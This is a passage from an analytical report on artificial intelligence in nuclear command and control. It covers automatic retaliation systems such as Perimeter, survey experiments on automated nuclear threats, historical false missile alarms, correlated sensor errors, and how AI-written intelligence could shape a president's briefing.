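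Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, including during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and President Lyndon Johnson approved a similar version in 1964. Another plan, known as Furtherance, called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional and regardless of which country was responsible. In October 1968, Johnson approved changes that called for a limited response against the country responsible. Furtherance involved no computer, but it had the main defect that people fear in an automatic system, because it fixed the response before anyone knew what had happened.

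Blair said that President Clinton quietly scaled back pre-delegation around 1993 but let the military keep the codes distributed under earlier arrangements. A 2016 State Department advisory report ruled the practice out, except possibly when nobody can reach the senior leadership. Outsiders do not know whether any U.S. pre-delegation remains. They know even less about China, where the political scientist Fiona Cunningham thinks pre-delegation to submarines "cannot be ruled out".

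Peter Feaver told Congress in 2017 that the practice could frustrate an enemy's plans for a first strike but would raise the risk of unauthorised or confused use. Automatic launch involves a similar trade-off. It removes the risk that an officer will disobey or panic, but also the chance that an officer will notice something is wrong.

### How automatic was Perimeter?

The Soviet Union's solution to the same problem was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. According to *Delegating Destruction*, somebody first had to activate it. It then used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

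Published accounts disagree about that last step. Engadget's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, a book excerpt, likewise leaves the decision to a junior officer. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, summarises a 2009 report in *Wired* magazine in which authority passes to one man with a launch button. Daily Kos (2009), a political blog, describes three or four duty officers with a checklist. They had to confirm that the system was switched on, that they had lost contact with the leadership, and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. If all three were true, they could launch command rockets, which would then transmit the launch order to the main missiles. Other descriptions mention no officer, and Ford treats Perimeter as a machine apparently built to act alone.

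Some of the confusion may come from the name, because most writers use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" for the same system. In the Daily Kos account, "Dead Hand" was a fully automatic version that Soviet planners drew up and then abandoned because they thought it too risky to leave the decision to a computer. If that is right, writers who describe a machine that launches by itself may be describing the abandoned plan. A blog is a weak source for this, and the other accounts may rely on the same few informants, but most of them do describe a human in the bunker.

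The Perimeter officer would have little to judge if his checklist repeated what the sensors had already reported. But he could still doubt the sensors, as Petrov doubted his computer in 1983, and nothing would launch until he acted. Perimeter therefore kept a human in the loop but took the decision away from the country's leaders.

Russia's Perimeter system may have made a hasty launch less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning and trusts that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to fire at once. That benefit depends on the system working. Viktor Yesin, a retired Russian general, said in an interview translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy that Perimeter still works and that Russia has improved it, but that it could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike.

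### An American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed a similar system for the United States in a 2019 article, "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". In a later article they argued that the country needed one "more than ever". They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might destroy the American command system before the president could order retaliation. They hoped that guaranteed retaliation would deter an enemy from attempting one.

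Critics of automatic retaliation, including Zachary Kallenborn, Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, stress that such a system could fail. Early warning systems produced false alarms during the Cold War, and automation has failed in other fields where testing is better. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner contributed to two fatal crashes. Machine learning adds to the problem because it is hard to inspect how it produces its outputs. A fast system might also leave people no time to correct a mistake. In 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but no one could undo a nuclear launch. An intruder might also tamper with the system to start a war or prevent retaliation.

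The critics' case is stronger against some designs than others. Perimeter required both nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and silence from the leadership, and a false alarm on a radar screen would satisfy neither condition. A system designed to respond to a very fast attack might have to act before the warheads landed, relying only on warning systems, which have produced false alarms.

There are also less drastic remedies than this proposal. American missile submarines would probably survive a first strike, so the weak point is getting an order to them. Airborne command posts already exist to do that, and a president could name officers to take over if the leadership died. Those arrangements also carry risks, as Admiral Felt's case shows, but they leave the decision with someone who can find out what has happened.

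### Would an automated threat be more frightening?

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, but Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in August 2026, worry that a government could use it to deter others from responding to its aggression. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if the NATO alliance intervened. NATO might not believe the threat, because its nuclear members could retaliate and destroy Russia. If a computer controlled the launch, NATO could no longer count on Russia's leaders to decide against it.

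The idea of handing a launch commitment to a computer comes from the theory of brinkmanship, which compares a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken. Two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Leaders can commit themselves less firmly by making public threats or putting weapons on high alert, but a person must still choose to launch. The political scientist Dan Reiter calls using a computer perhaps the most extreme form of commitment, since the computer is "untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal".

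*Delegating Destruction* tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on.

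The first two experiments used members of the public, each of whom read one version. The second used milder wording, which no longer said that a computer, and not Putin, would make the final decision. The third used members of parliament (MPs). Because there were so few of them, each read both versions, in random order.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
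| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make Russian nuclear use seem likelier if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 percent either way |
| Did it reduce support for intervening? | Yes | Not clearly: same direction, but not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem likelier? | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

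In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed intervening to defend Estonia, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. But between 42 and 47 percent still supported intervening. Automation also had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their views about military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automation to cause a backlash that would harm the country that used it. They suspect that any nuclear threat already alarms people so much that automation can add little to their alarm.

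The MPs' answers do not fit well with the theory that automated threats work because people find them more believable. The MPs did not find them more believable, but were still less willing to intervene. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when dealing with a computer that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make it easier to justify backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but in the study they more cautiously call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

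The scenario also removes a large practical difficulty, because participants were told as fact that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy, who could not see the software and might suspect a hidden override. Schwartz and Horowitz think that even an uncertain claim could add to the pressure. If so, a government might get some of the benefit by falsely claiming to have given a machine control. The experiments show why a reckless leader might want others to believe in an automatic system, but they are weaker evidence that anyone would build one. Schwartz and Horowitz firmly oppose building one.

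### Would a leader give up the decision?

Singer thinks no leader would let an AI start a nuclear war. He finds it hard to imagine elected politicians letting one choose even a Supreme Court judge. Any who proposed handing over the launch decision would face a public that does not trust the technology. Only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Singer thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to share power, and he sees the Chinese military's AI programme as an attempt to give Beijing tighter control over its forces.

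This is convincing for a leader who is alive and in contact with the forces. But Eisenhower's instructions and Perimeter were both meant for situations in which the leader was dead or out of reach. Leaders' confidence in their own judgement is no reason to reject such a system, because the alternative is that someone else decides or nobody does. An authoritarian ruler who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine that follows his instructions after his death. Public opposition would not have stopped Eisenhower either, because the public did not know about his instructions.

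The precedents suggest that leaders can be willing to give up the launch decision under narrow conditions, but they do not show a leader giving it to a machine. Eisenhower delegated it to officers. If the Daily Kos account is right, Soviet planners considered full automation and rejected it, even though they feared losing their entire leadership in a first strike. Several governments have pledged not to delegate the decision to a machine, but Russia, which Schwartz and Horowitz chose for their scenario, has made no such public pledge.

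### What the Chinese military is buying

Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military to potential suppliers, in which he writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco and colleagues, is from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper does not mention AI for nuclear decisions among the requests it describes, but it does not report that a search for such requests found none.

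The researchers' method could not support that conclusion in any case. They collected requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and used keyword searches and a language model to find those related to AI. A model translated all of these and extracted the main details, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves. They chose not to count the requests by military task because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

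The larger problem is that the researchers had no classified documents. They found no requests for major weapons systems, and many of the contracts were small and experimental, with deadlines of three to six months, and seem to have been aimed at companies new to military work. China would be very unlikely to seek a supplier for an automatic nuclear launch system through published requests, so we would expect to find no such request in the data whether or not the system existed.

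An earlier CSET project supports Singer's point better, though with less data. CSET examined 343 AI contracts from more than 66,000 Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. One of the researchers wrote in *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying* that China did not appear to be focused on "automated nuclear launch". Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common of the seven types of purchase the team studied, and most seemed designed to support human decisions. These records were also public, so they have the same limitation.

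The newer requests do include a good deal of decision-support software. The Chinese military asked for software that could follow world news, predict political tensions and help commanders plan a response to major events. Probasco and colleagues write that the military sees such tools partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officers. Software like this could influence a nuclear crisis even with no power to launch.

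Beyond these documents, Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese debates and developments on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that studies armaments, compared China, India and the United States. It relied heavily on technical journals, news and industry reports because official sources offered little clarity.

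Proof that a state had automated its launch decision would probably have to come from a leaked or declassified order, an insider, or the government itself. A government that wanted an automatic system to frighten an enemy or deter a first strike should want the enemy to know about it. But American presidents kept pre-delegation secret, which Ellsberg thought paradoxical because it could deter an attack on Washington only if the Soviet Union knew about it. The public got official confirmation of Eisenhower's instructions only in 1998, about forty years after he issued them. A government's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has kept humans in control. A promise to do so is also hard to check, because removing the need for an officer's approval could take only a few lines of software, and the change would not show up in satellite images.

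## Does AI make false warnings of attack more or less likely?

Even a president with full control of the launch decision could order a strike in response to a false warning. AI could make this less likely by helping warning teams tell missiles from harmless objects. But it could also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch, especially if the same software processes data from sensors that are meant to provide independent checks.

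### How a signal becomes a warning

A warning satellite detects heat, and software compares the heat source with recordings of earlier missile launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look much the same. The two US senators investigated the system after a series of false alarms. They found that it had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without swamping its operators with irrelevant signals, and that the military was still struggling to do both.

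From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, almost seven a day, about harmless signals or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. They called only four "threat assessment conferences", which brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They never called a "missile attack conference", which would have included the president.

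In two of those four cases, the sensors had detected something real. One was part of a rocket falling out of orbit, which a radar reported as a submarine-launched missile. The other was a Soviet training launch whose projected path looked unusual. Computer faults caused the other two warnings. Software that recognises missiles better could help with falling rockets, but it would do little about errors that enter the data after the recognition step.

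Comparing infrared with radar data catches recognition errors, such as mistaking a sunlit cloud for the heat of a missile. According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Hays (2026) thinks a report from the main infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be right if officers are allowed to call the president before they have formal confirmation.

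Hays traces automation in attack warning to the 1950s, when large computers began to process radar data for American air defence. The first missile warning radars used automatic filtering to pick out possible missiles from cluttered echoes, and by the 1970s satellite systems recognised missile plumes automatically. Today, if a heat source or flight path crosses a preset threshold, the system generates an alert.

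Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe current missile warning as rule-based. Engineers write the rules, and the same input always produces the same output. Machine learning software instead derives its own patterns from examples. The current debate is mostly about adding machine learning to a process that is already largely computerized.

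### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a simulation got into the live warning system, and screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a huge Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified records, disputes this and describes test software whose output moved "inexplicably" onto the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

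Warning staff contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, so there was some scepticism from the beginning.

Robert Gates, who later became secretary of defense, recounted that one of these alarms nearly reached the president. A military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June fault turned zeros into twos, which fits the figure of 2,200 but not 250.

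Early that June morning, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more eighteen seconds later. Staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, a Pentagon display showed submarine-launched missiles.

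The cause was a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in a device that turned NORAD's results into messages. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff could not see the mistake.

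Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts disbelieved the reports within minutes: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and each command post was seeing different numbers. The separate data routes were as important as the separate sensors, because they let staff check the sensors directly. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radar sent their data straight to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD. Other radars, including those that would track land-based missiles, reported only to NORAD.

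The same component had already caused a six-second false alarm on 28 May, and it caused another false alarm on 6 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, reports that engineers had changed the software after 3 June to recognise a repeat, but the software did not recognise this one immediately. NORAD later changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. It now told the officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data under most conditions.

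Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the computers' errors. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown likewise assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. But the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done something worse.

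The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when relations were much worse. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre near Moscow when the system reported one American missile launch, then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was false.

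Petrov later said that he was far from certain the alarm was false, but that he would have expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new satellite system. He had to make his report before ground radars could have detected any missiles. The radars eventually confirmed that there were none. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite had registered as missile exhaust.

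In January 1995, Russian radar detected a rocket off the coast of Norway. It was carrying scientific instruments to study the northern lights, but its flight resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The radar had worked properly, but the radar crews had not received the notice of the launch that Norway had issued weeks in advance. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the incident was.

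### How much should one alarm prove?

Even a very accurate sensor can give mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real system.

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over ten million days, the sensor would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Since 99 of roughly 1,099 alarms would be real, an alarm would mean about a 9% chance of attack.

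Now suppose that a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100. In 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks. The sensor would detect 99 of them and give only about one false alarm, so an alarm from the same sensor would now mean about a 99% chance of attack.

| Evidence | Chance of attack in calm times | Chance of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor gives an alarm | 9% | 99% |
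| A second, independent sensor also gives an alarm | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| A second sensor that shares all the first one's errors also gives an alarm | 9% | 99% |
| A second, independent sensor detects nothing | 0.1% | 50% |

In calm times, a single alarm is probably a mistake, but a second alarm from an independent sensor makes an attack nearly certain. By chance, the second sensor would give a false alarm alongside only one in 10,000 of the first sensor's false alarms. But if the second sensor makes all the same errors as the first, its alarm adds no evidence of an attack.

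The bottom row is closest to what happened in 1979 and 1980, when warning staff checked other sensors and found nothing. That result would leave about a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack in calm times but even odds in the crisis, because the second sensor might have missed a real attack. This supports Sagan's worry. The check that resolved the 1980 alarm might not have reassured officials who already expected a war.

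The crisis figures also depend on leaders judging the danger correctly, and a better sensor would not correct a misjudgment. If leaders believed the daily chance of attack was 1 in 100 but it was really 1 in 10,000, they would be 99% sure that a single alarm meant a real attack, when the probability was about 50%.

### When the same AI processes several sensors

Satellites and radars are unlikely to make the same mistakes if each has its own equipment and processing. AI could weaken that independence even if the sensors stayed the same. For example, a contractor might train the software for both on the same simulated attacks, or build both programs from the same underlying model. Both programs could then misread the same unusual event.

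Even a small overlap in the sensors' false alarms matters. In the calm-times example, suppose the second sensor repeats just 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms. If both then raised an alarm, the chance that both were wrong would be about 1 in 11 instead of about 1 in 1,000, and people in the command centre couldn't tell from the displays that the risk was higher.

Software that combines data from many sensors may produce better assessments than any one sensor, but officers who see only the combined result cannot tell whether the sensors agreed. In 1980, staff caught the false warning because they could compare NORAD's processed data with data that had not passed through its computers. If every command post had received the same combined picture, staff would not have had the clue that each post was seeing a different attack.

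A confidence score can also lead people to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the software uses intelligence about a crisis to arrive at a score of 99%. An officer who assumes the score is based only on sensor data, and then factors in a personal belief that war is close, will become more certain without learning anything new. To prevent this, the display would need to show which data went into the score.

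Military planners can keep much of the benefit of AI by using it in some parts of the system and keeping a separate route for data from at least one kind of sensor. That route should use different software, tested by a different team on different data. The rule-based programs already in service could do this job even if they are less accurate, because a check that fails independently of the AI may be more useful than a more accurate one that fails at the same time.

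### What AI could improve

The best argument for AI is that people already have more data than they can examine in a few minutes. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes several ways AI could help. It could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. It could also look for odd patterns in the readings that suggest a broken sensor.

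In the illustrative example, if the false alarm rate were cut to a tenth, the probability that a single alarm during a calm period signals a real attack would rise from 9% to about 50%. False alarms would occur about once every 270 years instead of once every 27. Improving detection from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the 9% probability, though it would reduce the risk of missing an attack.

AI might also reduce the risk of missing a real attack. Hays notes that hypersonic weapons are harder to track and that the United States has closed its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, leaving gaps in coverage. Software that combined weak signals from many sensors could find a missile that no single sensor had clearly identified.

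Faster sorting of warning data could also give people more time to think. Hays suggests that clearer data would allow longer conferences with more decision-makers. This is plausible, but a commander could equally use the time to prepare a faster launch.

Past false alarms suggest where AI would have made a difference. A program that compared radar tracks with notices of scientific launches might have identified the Norwegian rocket if someone had entered Norway's notice. AI software could probably have spotted that the random twos in June 1980 made no sense, but so could a simple error check. An AI system's ability to recognize the cloud reflections of 1983 would have depended on whether its training data included similar ones.

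The 1979 false alarm is a less encouraging case. Nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train an AI largely on simulated ones. The false data in 1979 came from a simulated attack, so an AI trained this way might have rated it as a very convincing match for a real one.

### What AI could get wrong

The lack of real attacks also makes the software harder to test. Developers can show that it recognises single test launches, but a real attack might involve hundreds of missiles, decoys and damaged sensors all at once. Mishra and Reiner point out that military training data is limited compared with commercial data. More simulations would help only as far as their designers had correctly guessed what an attack would look like.

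Machine learning systems can also misjudge inputs unlike anything in their training data while reporting high confidence. Rule-based software makes mistakes too, as it did with the cloud reflections, but an engineer can usually find the rule that produced an alarm. Machine learning is harder to inspect, so an officer might see a confidence score of 97% without knowing whether it came from a clear missile track or from something that happened to resemble one.

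Agahi also distinguishes between detecting a launch and deciding that it is a threat. In March 1980, sensors correctly detected four Soviet missiles, but these were part of a training exercise. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that duty officers quickly dismissed most of the Soviet Union's dozens of test launches, partly because of the direction the missiles flew. An AI could learn that rule, but it may lack information about a diplomatic message or a political reason for an unusual test.

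An adversary could also try to deceive the software or tamper with its data. People might accept a machine's assessment too readily. Petrov's computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and he overruled it partly because he knew the system was new. An officer would have less reason to doubt an AI system that had been right for ten years.

None of this shows that machine learning would perform worse than existing software, and it will probably perform better at routine sorting, where there are many recorded examples. The case against it is strongest for the rare and ambiguous events that reach senior commanders, because there are few examples to learn from and mistakes matter most.

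### What the military uses, plans and wants

Public sources describe American plans reasonably clearly but give a poor picture of what is operating in secret. The conclusions they support differ from system to system.

Missile warning still relies on the rule-based software that Mishra and Reiner describe. They also cite NORAD's Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. A 2021 news report described Pathfinder as using AI. Mishra and Reiner present it as an improvement to early warning but do not say whether it contributes to the formal assessment of a nuclear attack.

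Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Hays reports that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI to distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Neither account shows that the military uses these tools in nuclear warning.

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the engine would combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence to produce "confidence-scored alerts". It should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The alerts could go to an analyst for approval, to a system that a human only supervises,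 or to an automated process.

The request covers space and missile threats and, as Peck describes it, does not mention nuclear launch decisions. Companies must show that their software is faster and more accurate than existing systems. The requirements Peck lists include figures for speed and data volume, but none for false alarms or how often different sensors make errors at the same time. Classified documents may include the missing figures. If they do not, companies will have a stronger incentive to make the software fast than to make it a good check on other systems.

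**Official intentions.** In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command said it wanted to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and mentioned opportunities to move towards adopting it in nuclear systems. In January 2026, Hays found that the United States had not explicitly decided to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He considers automated threat assessment with opaque models high-risk, and monitoring the condition of sensors low-risk.

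Saltini and colleagues think that AI is very likely already being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because that work involved scientific research and assessing the risks of AI models, which is very different from running a missile warning system. They could still be right, since much of NC3 is secret.

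The more immediate change may come from new sensors. The United States is adding many smaller satellites, some commercial, to its older warning satellites. Officials have certified the older ones for nuclear use through rigorous checks that they will work as intended even under attack. Hays warns that the military is deploying the new networks faster than it can decide how to certify them. Commanders may have to decide how much weight to give uncertified data, possibly after AI has combined it with data from certified satellites.

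### Tests that would settle the matter

The military could answer much of this question by running new software alongside the old on the same live data, without connecting the new software to the alert system. Testers could then count how often each version raised a false alarm, missed a known launch or took too long. Space launches and missile tests would provide real examples with known answers, and archives of past sensor data would provide many more.

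Testers would first have to agree on what counts as a false alarm. Brzezinski told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978) that there had been seven since 1960, and that NORAD's commander had reported no confidence in any of them. NORAD officials later told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications faults might transmit false information two or three times a year. They had kept no records of these faults before June 1980.

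It is hard to prove that a system's false alarm rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that a system gives false alarms on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) of data with no false alarms. Replaying recordings is quicker than waiting, but even fifty years of recordings would not be enough. Testers could add artificial data, but the result would then depend on how realistic that data was.

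The most useful measurement would be how often the software for different sensors fails on the same event. Testers could introduce reflections, falling debris, faulty components and exercise data, including reconstructions of the 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995 alarms, and see whether one sensor's error appeared in another's assessment. They should keep some kinds of event secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the software to pass the test. They should also check whether the software's confidence scores are accurate. About nine in ten of the events it scores at 90% should be real missiles.

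Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who had handled the false data so well in 1980 could have recognised a real attack that came straight after it. An AI that learned to dismiss a faulty sensor's reports might also dismiss a true report. A good test should include this harder problem. Testers could mix false data with a realistic attack, then measure how many missiles the software missed and how long it took to recover.

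These tests could show whether AI reduces known kinds of false alarm and whether its errors are independent, but not how it would handle a real nuclear attack or how likely an attack is on the day an alarm sounds. Until the military has measured how often two sensors that use similar AI err at the same time, it has no good reason to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

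## Can decision-makers check what AI tells them?

In a crisis that builds over days, a president receives sensor warnings, but much of the briefing comes from intelligence reports and staff papers. AI can shape these documents long before anyone asks for a decision.

### From a satellite image to the briefing

Suppose a satellite photographs twelve trucks leaving a missile base during a tense week. The US military already uses AI for some of the steps below, and officers have proposed using it for others.

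| Step | What the AI does | What the next person does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Image analysis | Labels all twelve trucks as mobile missile launchers | Four of the labels were doubtful |
| Summary | Condenses forty reports into one page | One report mentioned a planned exercise |
| Assessment | Drafts a judgement that the other side is probably preparing to launch | The draft relies on the labels and the summary |
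| Options | Proposes three strikes on the launchers | Waiting for another satellite image was also possible |
| Briefing | Shortens "probably preparing" to "preparing" | The analysts had doubts |

People stay in charge throughout, with an analyst signing the assessment, a general endorsing the options and the president choosing one. But once the planners start work, they assume the other side is preparing to launch and ask only how to stop it. If the president asks the general how sure the analysts are, the general will answer honestly, but from a paper that no longer mentions the exercise or the doubtful labels.

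Human staffs lose caveats too. If each of the four hand-offs preserved an important caveat 90 percent of the time, the caveat would reach the president only about 66 percent of the time. With software that preserved it 99 percent of the time at each hand-off, the figure would be about 96 percent, so AI could make briefings more faithful. The danger is greater if one model does several of the steps, because it may treat the same fact as unimportant each time.

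To find the mistake, someone would have to go back to the images and the forty reports. In a slow crisis, an analyst could do that in an afternoon, but would need a reason to look. After a missile warning, there would not be enough time in the few minutes available. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), thirty specialists who met in Washington in February 2025 were more worried about AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people could validate without time pressure.

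### False confidence from outside the nuclear network

Shanahan thinks the analyst may have no such reason, because nobody will know that AI was involved. American doctrine gives nuclear command five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Monitoring includes following world events, so it draws on ordinary intelligence. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and the Federation of American Scientists puts the whole network at over 200 programmes. Many conventional sensors, weapons and computer networks also feed into these systems without being part of NC3.

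Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter these surrounding systems, and he expects mistakes that are hard to trace. Several models working together can produce results that nobody programmed. AI agents would add to the confusion because they carry out tasks across networks with little supervision. Testing each system separately would not reveal such problems, and he writes that no current simulation can reproduce the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

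Shanahan gives no example of this happening, and he accepts that some of the effects may differ little from mistakes made before AI. In September 2025, he also called language models too "brittle" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved greatly since then, which weakens that part of his case.

Better models do not remove the problem of unchecked errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has read many accurate AI summaries may see little reason to check the next one against its source reports.

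### What the US military uses now

The clearest public evidence of AI in wartime decisions comes from the 2026 war with Iran, in which the United States used conventional weapons. US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues write that it gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Before the war with Iran, twenty people in an Army corps used the system to match the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than two thousand. A smaller team also means that far fewer people have looked at the raw material and might notice an error.

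Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, likewise report that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. In June 2026 they judged that putting AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence, operations and office work, although some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI in NC3 cybersecurity. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described AI as already helping with intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support across the nuclear enterprise. Both accounts could be right, because a military that gives nuclear projects low priority can still supply nuclear planners with the same general-purpose tools as everyone else.

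Participants in the 2025 workshop counted the rule-based software in NC3's early warning system as an older kind of AI. They thought the military was probably exploring machine learning for NC3 too, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Much of NC3's equipment was too old to run modern AI. Shanahan's statement that no state intended to put AI directly into NC3 is consistent with the participants' view only if he was not counting rule-based software as AI.

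The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe three stages in JADC2, "sense, make sense and act", with AI doing much of the "make sense" stage. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the network and measure its progress. The strategy shows that the Pentagon wants conventional and nuclear command to share information, but it doesn't show that any nuclear command post now receives AI-written assessments through JADC2.

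General Cotton said in 2024 that he hoped AI would speed up work on surveillance data and on tracking the status of his own forces, Trevithick reported. He also said that Strategic Command had nothing like the computer in *WarGames* and never would.

Daniel Boguslaw's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026) argues from government documents, contracts and commanders' statements that the intelligence tools used in Iran are coming to the nuclear arsenal. He expects them to support "left of launch" operations, which use sabotage, cyber attack or air strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI would help to predict a launch and choose what to hit. If Boguslaw is right, the example of the twelve trucks is close to how the tools are meant to be used. Scharre and Depp's more cautious judgement, published three days later, differs from his mainly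 over how soon this will happen.

### Do people follow wrong advice?

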